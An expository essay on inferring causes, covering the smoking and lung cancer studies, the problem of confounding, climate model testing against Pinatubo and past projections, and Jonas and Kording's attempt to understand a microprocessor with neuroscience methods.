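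The study ran for half a century. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, reported on 34,439 male doctors up to 2001. Each year lung cancer killed 0.17 of every 1,000 lifelong non-smokers. The rate was 1.31 for men smoking 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 2.33 for 15 to 24, and 4.17 for 25 or more. The heaviest smokers had about 25 times the non-smokers' risk of dying from lung cancer, half the 1950 estimate, but the risk again rose with the amount smoked.

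Poor memory and biased interviewers could not explain these results. A confounder still could, because the doctors had decided for themselves whether to smoke.

### Fisher's hidden gene

The statistician Ronald Fisher had done more than anyone to establish random assignment in experiments. In 1957 and 1958 he accepted that smoking and lung cancer were linked, but argued that a gene might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to cancer. He cited data showing that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than non-identical twins, as evidence that genes affect smoking. He also pointed to a 1950 finding that, among smokers, 61.6 per cent of the lung cancer patients said they inhaled, compared with 67.2 per cent of the controls, although inhaling ought to make smoke more dangerous. Fisher was a pipe smoker and advised the tobacco industry, but his objection needed an answer because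 neither study had ruled out such a gene.

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues showed how strong a hidden trait would have to be. Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer. People with the trait get the disease at a rate a, and people without it at a lower rate b, whether they smoke or not. If a share p₁ of smokers have the trait, the smokers' overall rate is ap₁ + b(1 − p₁), which equals b + (a − b)p₁. If a share p₀ of non-smokers have it, their rate is b + (a − b)p₀. The smokers' relative risk r is the first rate divided by the second:

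r = [b + (a − b)p₁] / [b + (a − b)p₀]

If nobody gets the disease without the trait, b is 0 and r equals p₁/p₀. Otherwise, dividing the numerator and denominator by (a − b) gives p₁ and p₀, each plus the same positive amount. Adding the same amount to both brings the ratio closer to 1, so r is less than p₁/p₀. Therefore, if smokers have r times the risk of non-smokers, the trait must be at least r times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

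Suppose smokers have nine times the risk. If 10 per cent of non-smokers have the trait, at least 90 per cent of smokers must have it. The trait can't be present in 12 per cent of non-smokers, because 108 per cent of smokers would then need to have it. The doctors who smoked 25 or more a day had about 25 times the risk, so at most 4 per cent of non-smokers could have the trait.

These figures overstate how much Fisher's trait could explain, because they assume that people without it never get lung cancer. If the trait multiplied the risk by 20 and a tenth of non-smokers had it, the non-smokers' average rate would be 2.9 times the rate among people without the trait. Even if every smoker had the trait, their risk relative to non-smokers would be 20/2.9, or about 6.9.

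Known genetic differences had much smaller effects than this. Reiss, in *Two Approaches to Reasoning from Evidence*, cites blood type, which could account for a difference in cancer risk of only about 20 per cent. He accepts that no amount of evidence can completely rule out a hidden gene, and argues that how much evidence to demand depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. An unnecessary warning would harm the tobacco industry and spoil some people's pleasure, but failing to give a necessary one would lead to many deaths.

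### People who quit, and twins

Quitting does not change a person's genes, so if Fisher was right it should not reduce the risk of lung cancer. Doll and Peto (1976), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, compared doctors who had stopped with doctors of the same age who had continued. Men who had stopped 5 to 9 years earlier died of lung cancer at 35 per cent of the rate of those who continued. After 15 years or more, the rate was down to 11 per cent of that of continuing smokers, still about twice the rate in lifelong non-smokers. Men who had stopped less than five years earlier seemed to have gained nothing, but 5 of the 15 deaths in that group were of men who quit after developing the disease.

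A defender of Fisher could reply that the gene also makes quitting harder, so the men who quit were mostly those without it. Doll and Peto acknowledged that men do not stop smoking at random, but they had a comparison that did not depend on who quit. Between 1951 and 1971, average smoking among all the doctors fell from 9.1 cigarettes a day to 3.6, while British men in general did not cut down nearly as much. In the later years of the study, the doctors' lung cancer deaths, as a percentage of the number expected at national rates, fell by about 1.4 percentage points a year. The percentage for other cancers did not change.

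Many of the doctors had quit smoking because of the study's findings. A study is usually harder to interpret when it changes its subjects' behavior, but here the change produced something close to a natural experiment.

Twins provide a more direct test. Identical twins have the same genes, so if one smokes and the other doesn't, Fisher's theory implies they have the same risk of lung cancer. Such pairs are scarce and the disease is uncommon, so early twin studies had few deaths to compare. Doll and Peto noted that one of these studies, from Sweden, did not support Fisher's theory. Later studies with more twins found that the smoker was several times as likely to get lung cancer as the twin who didn't smoke.

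The puzzle about inhaling was partly a problem of measurement. Smoke contains carbon monoxide, which binds to haemoglobin in the blood. Doll and Peto reported early results showing that carbon monoxide was bound to 4.6 per cent of haemoglobin in smokers who said they did not inhale or inhaled only slightly, 5.2 per cent in deep inhalers who had smoked as many cigarettes that day, and 0.6 per cent in non-smokers. People who said they did not inhale were evidently taking in plenty of smoke, but nobody yet knew where in the lungs it settled.

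### Hill's viewpoints

In a 1965 lecture, Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that a link is causal:

- **Strength:** how large the relative risk is.
- **Consistency:** whether different researchers find the link in different places.
- **Specificity:** whether the suspected cause is linked to one disease or to many.
- **Temporality:** whether the suspected cause comes first.
- **Biological gradient:** whether more exposure brings more disease.
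- **Plausibility:** whether there is a known mechanism.
- **Coherence:** whether the explanation fits what else is known about the disease.
- **Experiment:** whether removing the suspected cause reduces the disease.
- **Analogy:** whether something similar has a similar effect.

The evidence on smoking did well on most of these. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes a 1964 review by an American government committee. Seven studies that followed people over time gave a combined relative risk of 10.8, and each found at least 4.9. The committee disregarded two tobacco company studies that found no extra deaths. Those studies compared tobacco workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to work.

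Hill did not intend the list as a test with a pass mark, and only temporality is strictly necessary for causation. Doll and Hill had themselves argued in 1950 that the link was specific to lung cancer. The doctors' study later connected smoking with many other diseases, so insisting on specificity would have counted against a real cause. A plausible mechanism can also mislead. *Why experiment?* describes how for decades doctors gave steroids to patients with severe head injuries, because steroids reduce swelling and doctors believed swelling in the skull killed these patients. A randomised trial published in 2005 found that the steroids made patients more likely to die.

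Researchers can use the list to look for rival explanations, but it has no rule for weighing one item against another. A confounder can also make a non-causal association meet several items at once. If heavy smokers drink more than light smokers, for example, a disease caused by alcohol will show a gradient with smoking.

### When the relative risk is small

Three causes of death in the doctors' study show how much relative risk matters here. The first two columns of figures give deaths per 1,000 men per year, from Doll and colleagues.

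| Cause of death | Lifelong non-smokers | Current cigarette smokers | Relative risk | Extra deaths among smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 0.17 | 2.49 | 14.6 | 2.32 |
| Coronary (ischaemic) heart disease | 6.19 | 10.01 | 1.6 | 3.82 |
| Accidents, injury and poisoning | 0.71 | 1.13 | 1.6 | 0.42 |

Smokers were 1.6 times as likely as non-smokers to die of heart disease, and the ratio was the same for deaths from accidents, injury or poisoning. Doll and colleagues think smoking causes much of the extra heart disease, but they attribute most of the extra deaths in the second group to heavy drinking, risk-taking and similar behaviour. A relative risk of 1.6 can therefore be mostly causal or mostly confounded, and researchers need other evidence to tell which. Heart disease also caused more extra deaths among smokers than lung cancer did, so a small relative risk can still mean more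 deaths than a large one.

Hormone therapy after the menopause shows how observation can mislead when the relative risk is modest. By the 1990s several large observational studies, including one of American nurses, had found that women who took hormones got coronary heart disease 40 to 50 per cent less often than women who didn't. Many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart. The Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, then randomly assigned 16,608 women to take oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The researchers stopped it early, in 2002, because the overall harms outweighed the benefits. The women taking hormones had about 29 per cent more coronary heart disease than those taking the placebo. This increase was barely distinguishable from chance, but the trial clearly did not show the large reduction doctors had expected.

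Researchers already knew that women who took hormones tended to be richer, better educated and more health-conscious, and to see doctors more often. Studies adjusted for some of these likely confounders but measured them imperfectly. Age may also explain part of the disagreement. Women in the trial were 63 on average, and many started hormones long after menopause, whereas most users in the observational studies had started near it. Researchers still debate whether hormones protect the heart if women start them early.

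Confounders can explain a twofold difference much more easily than a ninefold one. Suppose four independent factors each make women who don't take hormones 20 per cent more likely to get heart disease. Together they multiply the risk by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, so hormones would appear to halve the risk even if they did nothing. A ninefold difference would need about twelve such factors, all acting in the same direction. The apparent benefit of hormones also did not show a dose pattern nearly as steep as smoking's.

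### Causal density

The writer Jim Manzi uses the term "causal density" for the number of causes at work at once. *Why experiment?* illustrates it by comparing a planet with customers reading a new kind of credit card disclosure. Gravity alone can explain the planet's motion, but so many things influence the customers that some uncontrolled factor may always explain what they do, however good the model. This is one reason people are harder to study than planets, and why random assignment is so useful in medicine and social science.

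The number of causes matters less when one is much stronger than the rest. Lung cancer has many causes, including asbestos and radiation, but smoking dominated them among the British doctors, much as the Sun's gravity dominates the motion of a planet. Heart disease depends on blood pressure, diet, exercise, income, smoking and much else, and none of these dominates as much. A comparison between women who chose hormones and women who didn't could therefore easily mix the effect of hormones with the effects of several other causes.

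## The climate: one system, studied through models

People have raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half since the eighteenth century, and the Earth's surface has warmed by more than 1 °C. To find out how much of the warming the carbon dioxide caused, a researcher would ideally rerun the same period without the added carbon dioxide. Doll and Hill could compare smokers with non-smokers, but climate scientists have no second Earth with unchanged air to compare with ours.

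People have access to the climate in the loose sense that they are changing it, but they have little control over it. Burning fuel releases sulphur as well as carbon dioxide, and the sulphur forms a haze that reflects sunlight. The Sun and volcanoes also vary on their own. The surface now warms by only about 0.2 °C a decade, and consecutive years can differ by nearly as much, so it can take decades to find out whether a forecast was right.

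Researchers can study some parts of the climate separately. A physicist can fill a tube with carbon dioxide and measure how much infrared (heat) radiation the gas absorbs, and the same physics applies in the open air. But the tube has no ocean, ice or clouds, so the experiment can't measure feedbacks, which are effects of warming that lead to more or less warming. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker sea, which absorbs more sunlight. Feedbacks depend on how the parts of the climate are connected, so climate scientists do most of their controlled experiments on models.

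### How a climate model works

The simplest climate model is one equation. The Earth's temperature settles where the heat it sends to space equals the sunlight it absorbs:

S(1 − a)/4 = σT⁴

Here S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and a is the share the Earth reflects, about 0.3. We divide by 4 because the Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc of sunlight that the Earth blocks. The right-hand side is the heat that each square metre gives off at absolute temperature T, where σ is a physical constant. Solving for T gives about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The average surface temperature is actually about 15 °C, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the heat leaving the ground and radiate part of it back.

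Larger models replace this one temperature with thousands. Modellers divide the atmosphere, and often the ocean too, into a grid of boxes. Each box of air has a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The computer uses the laws of motion, the conservation of energy and mass, and the physics of radiation to calculate how every box will change over a short interval, such as half an hour. It then updates all the boxes and repeats the calculation. With half-hour steps, a simulated century takes about 1.75 million steps.

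*A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996) describes a model with 1980s physics whose boxes measured 8 degrees of latitude by 10 degrees of longitude, stacked in nine layers. Near the equator, one box covered nearly twice the area of France. The newer version halved both measurements, quadrupling the number of boxes. Smaller boxes usually need shorter time steps too, so this change can require eight times as much computing.

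A thundercloud is only a few kilometres wide, so thousands would fit into one of these boxes. Modellers represent processes this small with a parameterisation, a rule that estimates their effect from the averages in the box. For example, a rule might set cloud cover according to humidity. Basic physics does not fully determine the rule, so modellers choose one using observations, more detailed simulations and their own judgement. They also tune the model by adjusting uncertain numbers until the simulated climate looks realistic. In one run, Sato and colleagues made the simulated Sun about 1 per cent weaker so that the planet's incoming and outgoing energy would balance exactly.

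Even after this work, the errors can be larger than the effect under study. Doubling carbon dioxide initially reduces the heat escaping to space by about 3.7 watts per square metre. In the newer version that Sato and colleagues tested, the tropical oceans typically reflected 20 to 30 watts per square metre too much sunlight, although an error in outgoing heat partly offset this. To deal with such errors, modellers run the same model twice, changing only the carbon dioxide, and take the difference. This removes any error that is the same in both runs, but not errors in how clouds respond to warming, because those differ between the runs.

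### Warming below and cooling above

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published one of the first convincing calculations of this kind. Their model was a single column of air representing the average atmosphere, with no winds, continents or ocean currents. They assumed that relative humidity would stay the same as the air warmed, so the amount of water vapour would rise. When they doubled the carbon dioxide in the model, the surface warmed by about 2.4 °C and the stratosphere, the layer of air that starts roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, cooled.

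The stratosphere gets much of its heat from ozone, which absorbs sunlight, and loses heat largely because carbon dioxide radiates it to space. Adding carbon dioxide makes the layer lose heat more easily, so it should cool. If a brighter Sun were causing the surface warming, the stratosphere should warm too. A cooling stratosphere therefore helps distinguish the two explanations, and is the kind of trace Cleland calls a smoking gun.

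Weather balloons and satellites have since shown that the stratosphere has cooled. Some of the cooling happened because industrial chemicals destroyed part of the ozone, especially in the lower stratosphere. The effect of carbon dioxide is therefore better looked for in the upper stratosphere, which has cooled more. Manabe and Wetherald could not have tuned their model to match these records, most of which did not exist yet.

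### The eruption of Mount Pinatubo

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 was a natural experiment. Self, Zhao and colleagues, in *The Atmospheric Impact of the 1991 Mount Pinatubo Eruption*, estimated that about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide reached the stratosphere. The gas turned into droplets that reflected sunlight, and the cloud spread around the Earth in about three weeks. Neither human activity nor the weather had caused the eruption, so it was unlikely to share a cause with any temperature change that followed.

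James Hansen's group at NASA forecast the effect of the Mount Pinatubo eruption with a model they had already used to predict greenhouse warming. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast that strong cooling would begin late in 1991 and peak late in 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. The model's surface cooling was about half a degree, and the measured cooling that Sato and colleagues report reached 0.5 °C between September and November 1992. Global temperatures set new records later in the 1990s.

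The details matched less well. The model generally predicted somewhat too much surface cooling, and the northern winters of 1992 and 1993 were about 0.4 °C warmer than predicted. The droplets also absorbed heat and warmed the stratosphere for much longer than in the model. Hansen's group had assumed that the droplets would shrink within about six months, as one set of measurements had shown after the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico, but Pinatubo's droplets grew for about a year.

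Soden, Wetherald and colleagues (2002), in *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, used the eruption to test the water vapour feedback. Cooler air holds less water vapour, which should weaken the greenhouse effect and cool the surface further. The atmosphere did lose about 3 per cent of its water vapour after the eruption, and their model reproduced this drying. They then ran the model again with the feedback switched off, which is impossible in the real atmosphere, and the model no longer cooled enough to match the measurements.

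Pinatubo provides much less evidence about how far the Earth will eventually warm. Self and colleagues estimate that the Northern Hemisphere lost energy at a rate of about 4 watts per square metre, roughly as much as doubling carbon dioxide would add. A permanent loss of that size would cool the planet several times as much as Pinatubo did, but the droplets fell out within a few years, before the deep ocean could respond. Models that predict different amounts of long-term warming can therefore give similar forecasts for an eruption.

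Scientists also have few eruptions to compare. Sato and colleagues averaged the five that produced the most haze since about 1880 and found a peak cooling of 0.25 °C, give or take 0.1 °C, whereas simple models typically gave about 0.5 °C. Pinatubo alone matched the models better than the average did, but an El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, was under way at the same time.

### Comparing old projections with later temperatures

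A model that reproduces past temperatures may do so because modellers tuned it to them. A fairer test is to compare forecasts published years ago with what happened next. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to 17 projections from 1970 to 2001, following most of them up to 2017. It excludes a 2007 projection from the main comparison because ten years was too short to judge it.

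Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with measurements, meaning that the 95 per cent uncertainty range for the difference between projected and measured warming included zero. Four were too high and three too low. A projection depends on how much greenhouse gas people release as well as on how the climate responds to it, so a modeller who is right about the climate's response can still get the warming wrong by misjudging emissions.

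Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by dividing the change in temperature, ΔT, by the change in forcing, ΔF. Forcing is the push that greenhouse gases and haze give to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. They multiplied the result by 3.7, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

For example, if forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre while the temperature rises by 0.5 °C, the implied warming is 1.85 °C. This is the warming at about the time carbon dioxide has doubled, before the deep ocean has fully warmed in response. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

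They also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

| Projection | Period compared | Skill for temperature alone | Skill after allowing for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen and others, 1988, middle scenario | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

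Hansen's 1988 projection became famous through his testimony to the American Congress. Its middle scenario, which he thought the most plausible, gave about 54 per cent too much warming. Forcing in that scenario grew 27 per cent faster than it did in reality, largely because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases) than there turned out to be. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model still responded about 21 per cent too strongly. That error is within the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is so wide that calling the model "consistent" with observations overstates the agreement.

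Manabe's 1970 projection did worse once forcing was taken into account, although the uncertainty is large. Several models from the early 1970s left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made the response too strong. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. Their temperature forecasts were good partly because these two mistakes cancelled out.

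The 17 projections are also not fully independent tests, since three are scenarios from the same 1988 model and many share the same basic physics. Even so, the early forecasts are impressive. Modellers used physics to predict warming when scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so extending the recent trend would have wrongly predicted further cooling.

### Whether agreement can verify a model

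*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Suppose a colleague says that she will stay at home and write if it rains. Finding her at home writing does not prove that it is raining, because she may have another reason to stay in. Similarly, a wrong model's forecast may still match the measurements. Different models can give the same result, and errors within one model can cancel, which was later found to have happened in the 1970s projections.

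Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical one, where everything that matters is already specified. Natural systems are open; for example, a groundwater model requires data on how easily water passes through the rock everywhere, but researchers can measure this only where they drill. Drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere could change how the water flows.

Oreskes and colleagues took most of their examples from groundwater and geochemistry, where this was a practical problem. Modellers often fitted a model to half their data, tested it on the other half and called it verified if it passed. Usually the model didn't fit the second half, so they adjusted it again, which meant they were using the test data for tuning. In one review of five models whose forecasts researchers later checked, none had made accurate predictions. Oreskes and colleagues thought the same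 limits applied to many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

Their logical argument applies to every scientific theory, as they acknowledge, so it is no special reason to distrust climate models. They accept that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and that more numerous and more varied confirming observations make it more probable. Suppose a seriously wrong model has a 30 per cent chance of passing any one test. If three tests are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. But if the same lucky error would let it pass all three, the chance is still 30 per cent.

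The climate tests are partly independent of one another. Stratospheric cooling mostly tests how the models treat radiation in thin air, while warming over decades also depends on how fast the ocean takes up heat. The Pinatubo eruption tested the response to a sudden loss of sunlight. But the surface forecasts all depend on water vapour, and the early 1970s projections took their estimates of the climate's response from models like Manabe and Wetherald's. Passing all these tests is good evidence that the models have the main processes about right, but much weaker evidence that they have the exact amount of warming right.

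### How much warming from doubled carbon dioxide

Climate scientists summarise that amount as equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming once carbon dioxide doubles and the climate settles. Without feedbacks, the energy balance equation gives warming of about 3.7/(4σT³), or 1 °C. With feedbacks, each degree of warming causes changes that add a further f degrees, which add f² degrees, and so on. The total is 1 + f + f² + …, which equals 1/(1 − f) as long as f is less than 1.

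This makes the answer very sensitive to f. If f is 0.6, doubling carbon dioxide warms the Earth by 2.5 °C, and if f is 0.75, the warming is 4 °C. Water vapour is the largest feedback that adds to warming, but clouds cause much of the uncertainty. They both reflect sunlight and trap heat, and modellers have to represent them with parameterisations.

In 1979 a committee of American scientists put the sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and the IPCC still gave that range in 2013. Its latest full assessment, from 2021, gives a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range (at least a two-thirds chance) of 2.5 to 4 °C, and a very likely range (at least 90 per cent) of 2 to 5 °C. The range narrowed mainly because scientists combined different kinds of evidence, including studies of individual feedbacks, measured warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of ice ages and earlier warm periods.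 The newest models alone gave a wider range, from 1.8 to 5.6 °C.

This uncertainty persists despite the success of past projections, because a few decades of warming provide little evidence about the slower response that follows. RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, announced the results of Hausfather and colleagues with enthusiasm but accepted that "real uncertainties" about sensitivity remained.

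### Predicting the pattern without the details

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that some sciences would always be limited to general predictions. In a 1964 essay he measured the complexity of a phenomenon by the minimum number of variables a model needs to reproduce its characteristic patterns. When that number is very large, nobody can collect all the values. Scientists can still explain how the phenomenon works in general, which Hayek called an explanation of the principle. They can also predict what kind of thing will happen, but not exactly what, which he called a pattern prediction. His best example was Darwin's theory of evolution, which explains how species adapt but can't predict which species will appear.

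A weather forecast starts from the present state of the atmosphere, and small errors in that starting point grow. If an error of 0.1 °C doubled every two days, it would reach 12.8 °C after two weeks. Halving the initial error would delay this by only two days. No climate model can therefore predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in 2060. But modellers can run the same model many times from slightly different starting points and count how often heavy rain or extreme heat occurs. For this reason, Sato and colleagues planned 25 simulations of the years after 1990.

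Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, objects that Hayek relied too much on counting variables and too little on how they are connected. Even very simple structures can involve many variables, a point close to Weaver's about billiard balls. Fiori also argues that the number of relevant variables depends on the level at which someone studies a system. By Hayek's own measure, then, the atmosphere can be fairly simple for one question and extremely complex for another. Manabe and Wetherald needed only one column of air to show that the surface warms while the stratosphere cools, but forecasting tomorrow's weather requires a detailed map of the atmosphere.

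Hayek mostly worried about missing data. Scheall (2015), in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, points out that the theory may also be incomplete. If it leaves out an important variable, even perfect data would not give a precise prediction, and the theory would describe only part of the pattern. Hansen's group had a data problem when they guessed the size of Pinatubo's droplets. Modellers who left out the ocean's slow warming had a theory problem, which better measurements of carbon dioxide would not have fixed. Some gaps matter more than others, so counting them does not show how good a theory is. Scheall adds that there is no general way to decide whether a fuller theory with little data will predict more than a partial theory with plenty.

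Scheall argues that a prediction that leaves out the details can still be refuted, because any prediction with content rules something out, and observing what it rules out counts against the theory. Manabe and Wetherald's pattern ruled out a stratosphere that warmed as carbon dioxide rose, if nothing else was heating it. Hansen's forecast ruled out a record warm 1992. Vaguer predictions rule out less and so are harder to refute. Almost no observation would refute a forecast that doubling carbon dioxide will warm the Earth by between 1 and 6 °C.

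No single failure is conclusive, because scientists can always blame something other than the theory, as Le Verrier did when he proposed Vulcan. Hausfather and colleagues did something similar when they allowed for errors in forcing, which raised the number of successful projections from 10 to 14. Their correction is more credible than Vulcan was because scientists had measured carbon dioxide and methane in the air directly, without using the temperature record. The effect of reflective haze is much harder to measure, so modellers can more easily blame it when a forecast fails.

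## A computer chip: full experimental access that gave little understanding

Researchers can record every voltage in a simulated computer chip and disable any part of it. They can also replay the same second of activity as often as they like, which is impossible with the Earth's climate. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used such a simulation to test the standard methods of neuroscience.

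Neuroscientists often can't tell whether a method has given the right answer about a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Engineers designed the chip, and students learn how such chips work, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's results against the known answer.

The chip was the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how each chip's 3,510 switching transistors were connected. These transistors turn on or off according to their input voltage. Jonas and Kording ran three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, on a simulation of the chip and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play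 the games, so Jonas and Kording studied the chip as each game started up.

### What a correct explanation looks like

The chip repeats a short cycle. It reads an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the circuits needed to carry it out. Those circuits might add two numbers held in registers, which each store eight binary digits. The chip may then write the result back to memory. To run a game, the chip repeats this cycle a very large number of times.

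The neuroscientist David Marr, working with Tomaso Poggio, proposed explaining systems like this at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the hardware that carries out the procedure.

One part of the chip computes the sum of two numbers. Its procedure is the one children learn at school, but in binary. It adds the digits column by column from the right and carries 1 where necessary. In each column, the sum digit is 1 if an odd number of the incoming digits, counting the carry, are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. For example, adding 0101 (five) to 0011 (three) gives 1000 (eight). The hardware consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

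A complete description of the hardware may not reveal the procedure it carries out. *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers* (2019) points out that engineers can build the same adding circuit in different ways, and that a person with a pencil can follow the same procedure. Simulating a system doesn't guarantee understanding it either. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites artificial neural networks, which researchers can simulate completely but mostly admit they don't understand. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how small parts combine into circuits that compute, so a successful method would have led them towards registers, adders and the instruction cycle.

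### Wiring and activity

They had already taken a method that sorts the cells of a nervous system into types by their location and connections, and applied it to the transistors around three registers on the chip. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) reports that computer architects would recognise the resulting groups. One group stored digital states, two mostly inverted signals, and another controlled whether the registers sent data to a shared line or received it.

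By 2017 Jonas and Kording were less impressed by the transistor groups found by the wiring analysis. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the groups reflect a mixture of local and wider wiring rather than different kinds of part. The groups are still a partly correct description of the hardware, but naming them required the original circuit diagrams. The analysis also did not show that the chip follows instructions.

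Another common method is to plot a tuning curve, which shows how a neuron's activity varies with some property of what the animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, and plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they present as examples is directly involved in setting brightness. They think the curves probably reflect different stages of the game. The stage would then be a confounder, since it affects both which instructions the chip is running and what is on the screen.

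Correlations between transistors were misleading in a different way, because they made the transistors look independent when they were not. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that assumed independence badly mispredicted how often larger groups switched together. An adder shows how signals can be uncorrelated in pairs but still depend on each other as a group. In the rightmost column, with no incoming carry, the sum digit is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. If the inputs are random, knowing one doesn't help you guess the sum digit, but the two together determine it.

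Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching within regions of the chip, much as electrodes and scanners pick up the combined activity of many neurons. The averaged signals had rhythms that differed between regions, and their strength fell with frequency roughly as it does in brain recordings. Some neuroscientists take such patterns as clues to how brain regions communicate, but in the chip they were by-products of the computation. The chip is an example of Weaver's organised complexity, and averaging discards the information about how its parts are organised.

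To find out which regions influenced which, they used Granger causality. Suppose Y(t) is the activity of one region at time t. The method first predicts it from its own past:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t − 1) + a₂Y(t − 2) + … + a₂₀Y(t − 20) + error

It then adds the past values of another region, X, to the equation. If this makes the error smaller, X "Granger-causes" Y. Despite the name, this tests prediction. A falling barometer helps predict rain but doesn't cause it.

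The analysis correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that receives the results of arithmetic. However, it also suggested that two parts of the decoder communicated during *Donkey Kong*, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's effect on the other registers in *Pitfall*. Someone who didn't already know how the chip worked could not have told which of the inferred connections were real.

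Finally, Jonas and Kording looked for a few underlying patterns in the activity of all the transistors. They approximated each transistor's activity over 100,000 time steps as a weighted sum of the same six signals, with no negative values. This is called dimension reduction because six numbers at each moment replace 3,510. They then compared the six signals with 25 that they knew to be important in the chip. Two of the six closely followed the two phases of the clock that keeps the circuits in step, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

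The clock and the read-write signal were real features of the chip, and finding them was arguably the best result in the study. But Jonas and Kording could identify them only because they had the list of 25 to compare them with. They also chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable result. A clock and a read-write signal are compatible with almost any program, so finding them gives little idea of what the chip is computing.

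### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

Those methods all relied on watching the chip or tracing its wiring. Jonas and Kording also intervened on it, disabling every transistor one at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Neuroscientists do something similar when they study the effects of lesions, or damage to particular parts of a brain. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, while 1,560 stopped all three games and 200 stopped two. The remaining 186 stopped only one game. (These published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

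If disabling a transistor stops only *Donkey Kong*, the loss of that transistor caused the failure, because the experiment controlled everything else. But the transistor is not specialised for *Donkey Kong*. The game is a program stored on a cartridge, and the processor's transistors form general circuits, such as adders, that any program can use.

Suppose two games use the same adder, and disabling one transistor holds the carry into its 64s column at 0. The first game adds 20 and 30 and still gets 50, because that sum doesn't need the carry. The second game adds 40 and 30 and gets 6 instead of 70, and it may crash if this error occurs while it is preparing its first frame.

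Testing only three games makes this mistake more likely. Suppose a fifth of all programs need a certain transistor at startup, and that the games are independent. The chance that exactly one of three games needs it is 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or about 38 per cent. If the researchers then tried seven more games, the chance that none of them needed it would be 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. So about four in five of these apparently specialised transistors would turn out to be needed by at least one more game.

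Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. This makes no difference if a game needs the transistor to be on throughout, so some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to have no effect may be essential.

Scientists had warned about this kind of inference long before. *What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind* recalls a lecture by the neuroscientist Charles Gross, who imagined researchers pulling a tube out of a radio, hearing the radio whine and naming the tube "the whine center". Removing larger parts can give more sensible results. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a researcher who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with faulty displays share damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the card, but she doesn't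 know how the card produces a picture. Jonas and Kording accept that destroying a whole graphics chip could locate a function, but they regard that as only a first step towards understanding how the function works.

### How much the chip resembles a brain

An obvious objection is that engineers designed the chip with little redundancy, whereas brains evolved. *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders* (Mizusaki and O'Donnell, 2021) describes redundancy as present throughout the nervous system, so very different arrangements of cells and connections can do the same job. Jonas and Kording accept that nobody should generalise too readily from a processor to a brain, which also has many types of cell and works in parallel on a far larger scale.

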